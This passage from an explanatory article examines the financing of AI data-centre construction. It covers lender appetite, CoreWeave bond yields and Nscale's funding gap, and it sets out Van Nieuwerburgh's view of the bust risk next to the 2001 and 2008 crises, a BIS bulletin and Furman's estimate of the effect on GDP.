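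Evidence from the autumn is mixed. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced another $63 billion of financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease, which fits Epoch AI's argument. But Yicai also reports that the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds briefly reached about 16% that month, which means investors saw a serious chance of losses. Nscale, another computing company, told investors in September that it had no binding commitments for the money it needed to fulfill a contract with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion. OpenAI reduced the target for its next share sale from $30 billion to $20 billion.

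Lenders evidently still have plenty of money for projects backed by a strong company, but are much less willing to lend to others. Many of the planned campuses in the 183 GW belong to developers without such a guarantor. Higher interest rates alone may not stop these developers. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that builders were too "gung-ho" for recent rate increases to deter much development.

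### What could happen if revenue disappoints

Van Nieuwerburgh writes in the September draft, as Schneider reports, that "these developments do not imply that financial distress is imminent", and he thinks strong demand and better models could produce stable income. But Brown quotes him as saying that oversupply comes "sooner or later", as in every real estate cycle, and that prices then collapse.

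The paper had no discussants at the Brookings conference. The agenda, Brookings' *Fall 2026 Conference* (2026), lists two for each of the five papers with their own sessions, but none for the panel on AI, where three papers shared 75 minutes. The closest substitute is Klein's questioning on the podcast, where he compared ventures like Beignet with the structured investment vehicles of 2008, which banks also kept off their balance sheets.

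Van Nieuwerburgh accepted part of the comparison, according to 许's translation. The vehicles of 2008 held long-term mortgages but borrowed for short periods, so they failed as soon as lenders refused to renew. Most AI ventures, like Hyperion, borrow for about as long as their assets are supposed to last, which removes that danger. This argument is good for buildings but weaker for chips, because nobody knows how long chips will remain useful. Van Nieuwerburgh said no one can yet tell whether a slump would look like 2001, when technology shares crashed but banks were fine, or like 2008, when banks stopped lending to everyone else.

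Other economists are similarly cautious. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says the risks to financial stability "appear moderate" but depend on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Chicago Booth adds that an institution that owns technology shares, infrastructure funds, private credit and property debt can consider itself diversified even though all of them may depend on the same demand for AI.

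A bust at today's scale might have only a small direct effect on the economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the buildout has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. If both reversed, GDP would fall by roughly the same amount, but faster. Bank losses would do further damage, and a bust in 2032 would come after annual spending had reached several times its 2026 level.
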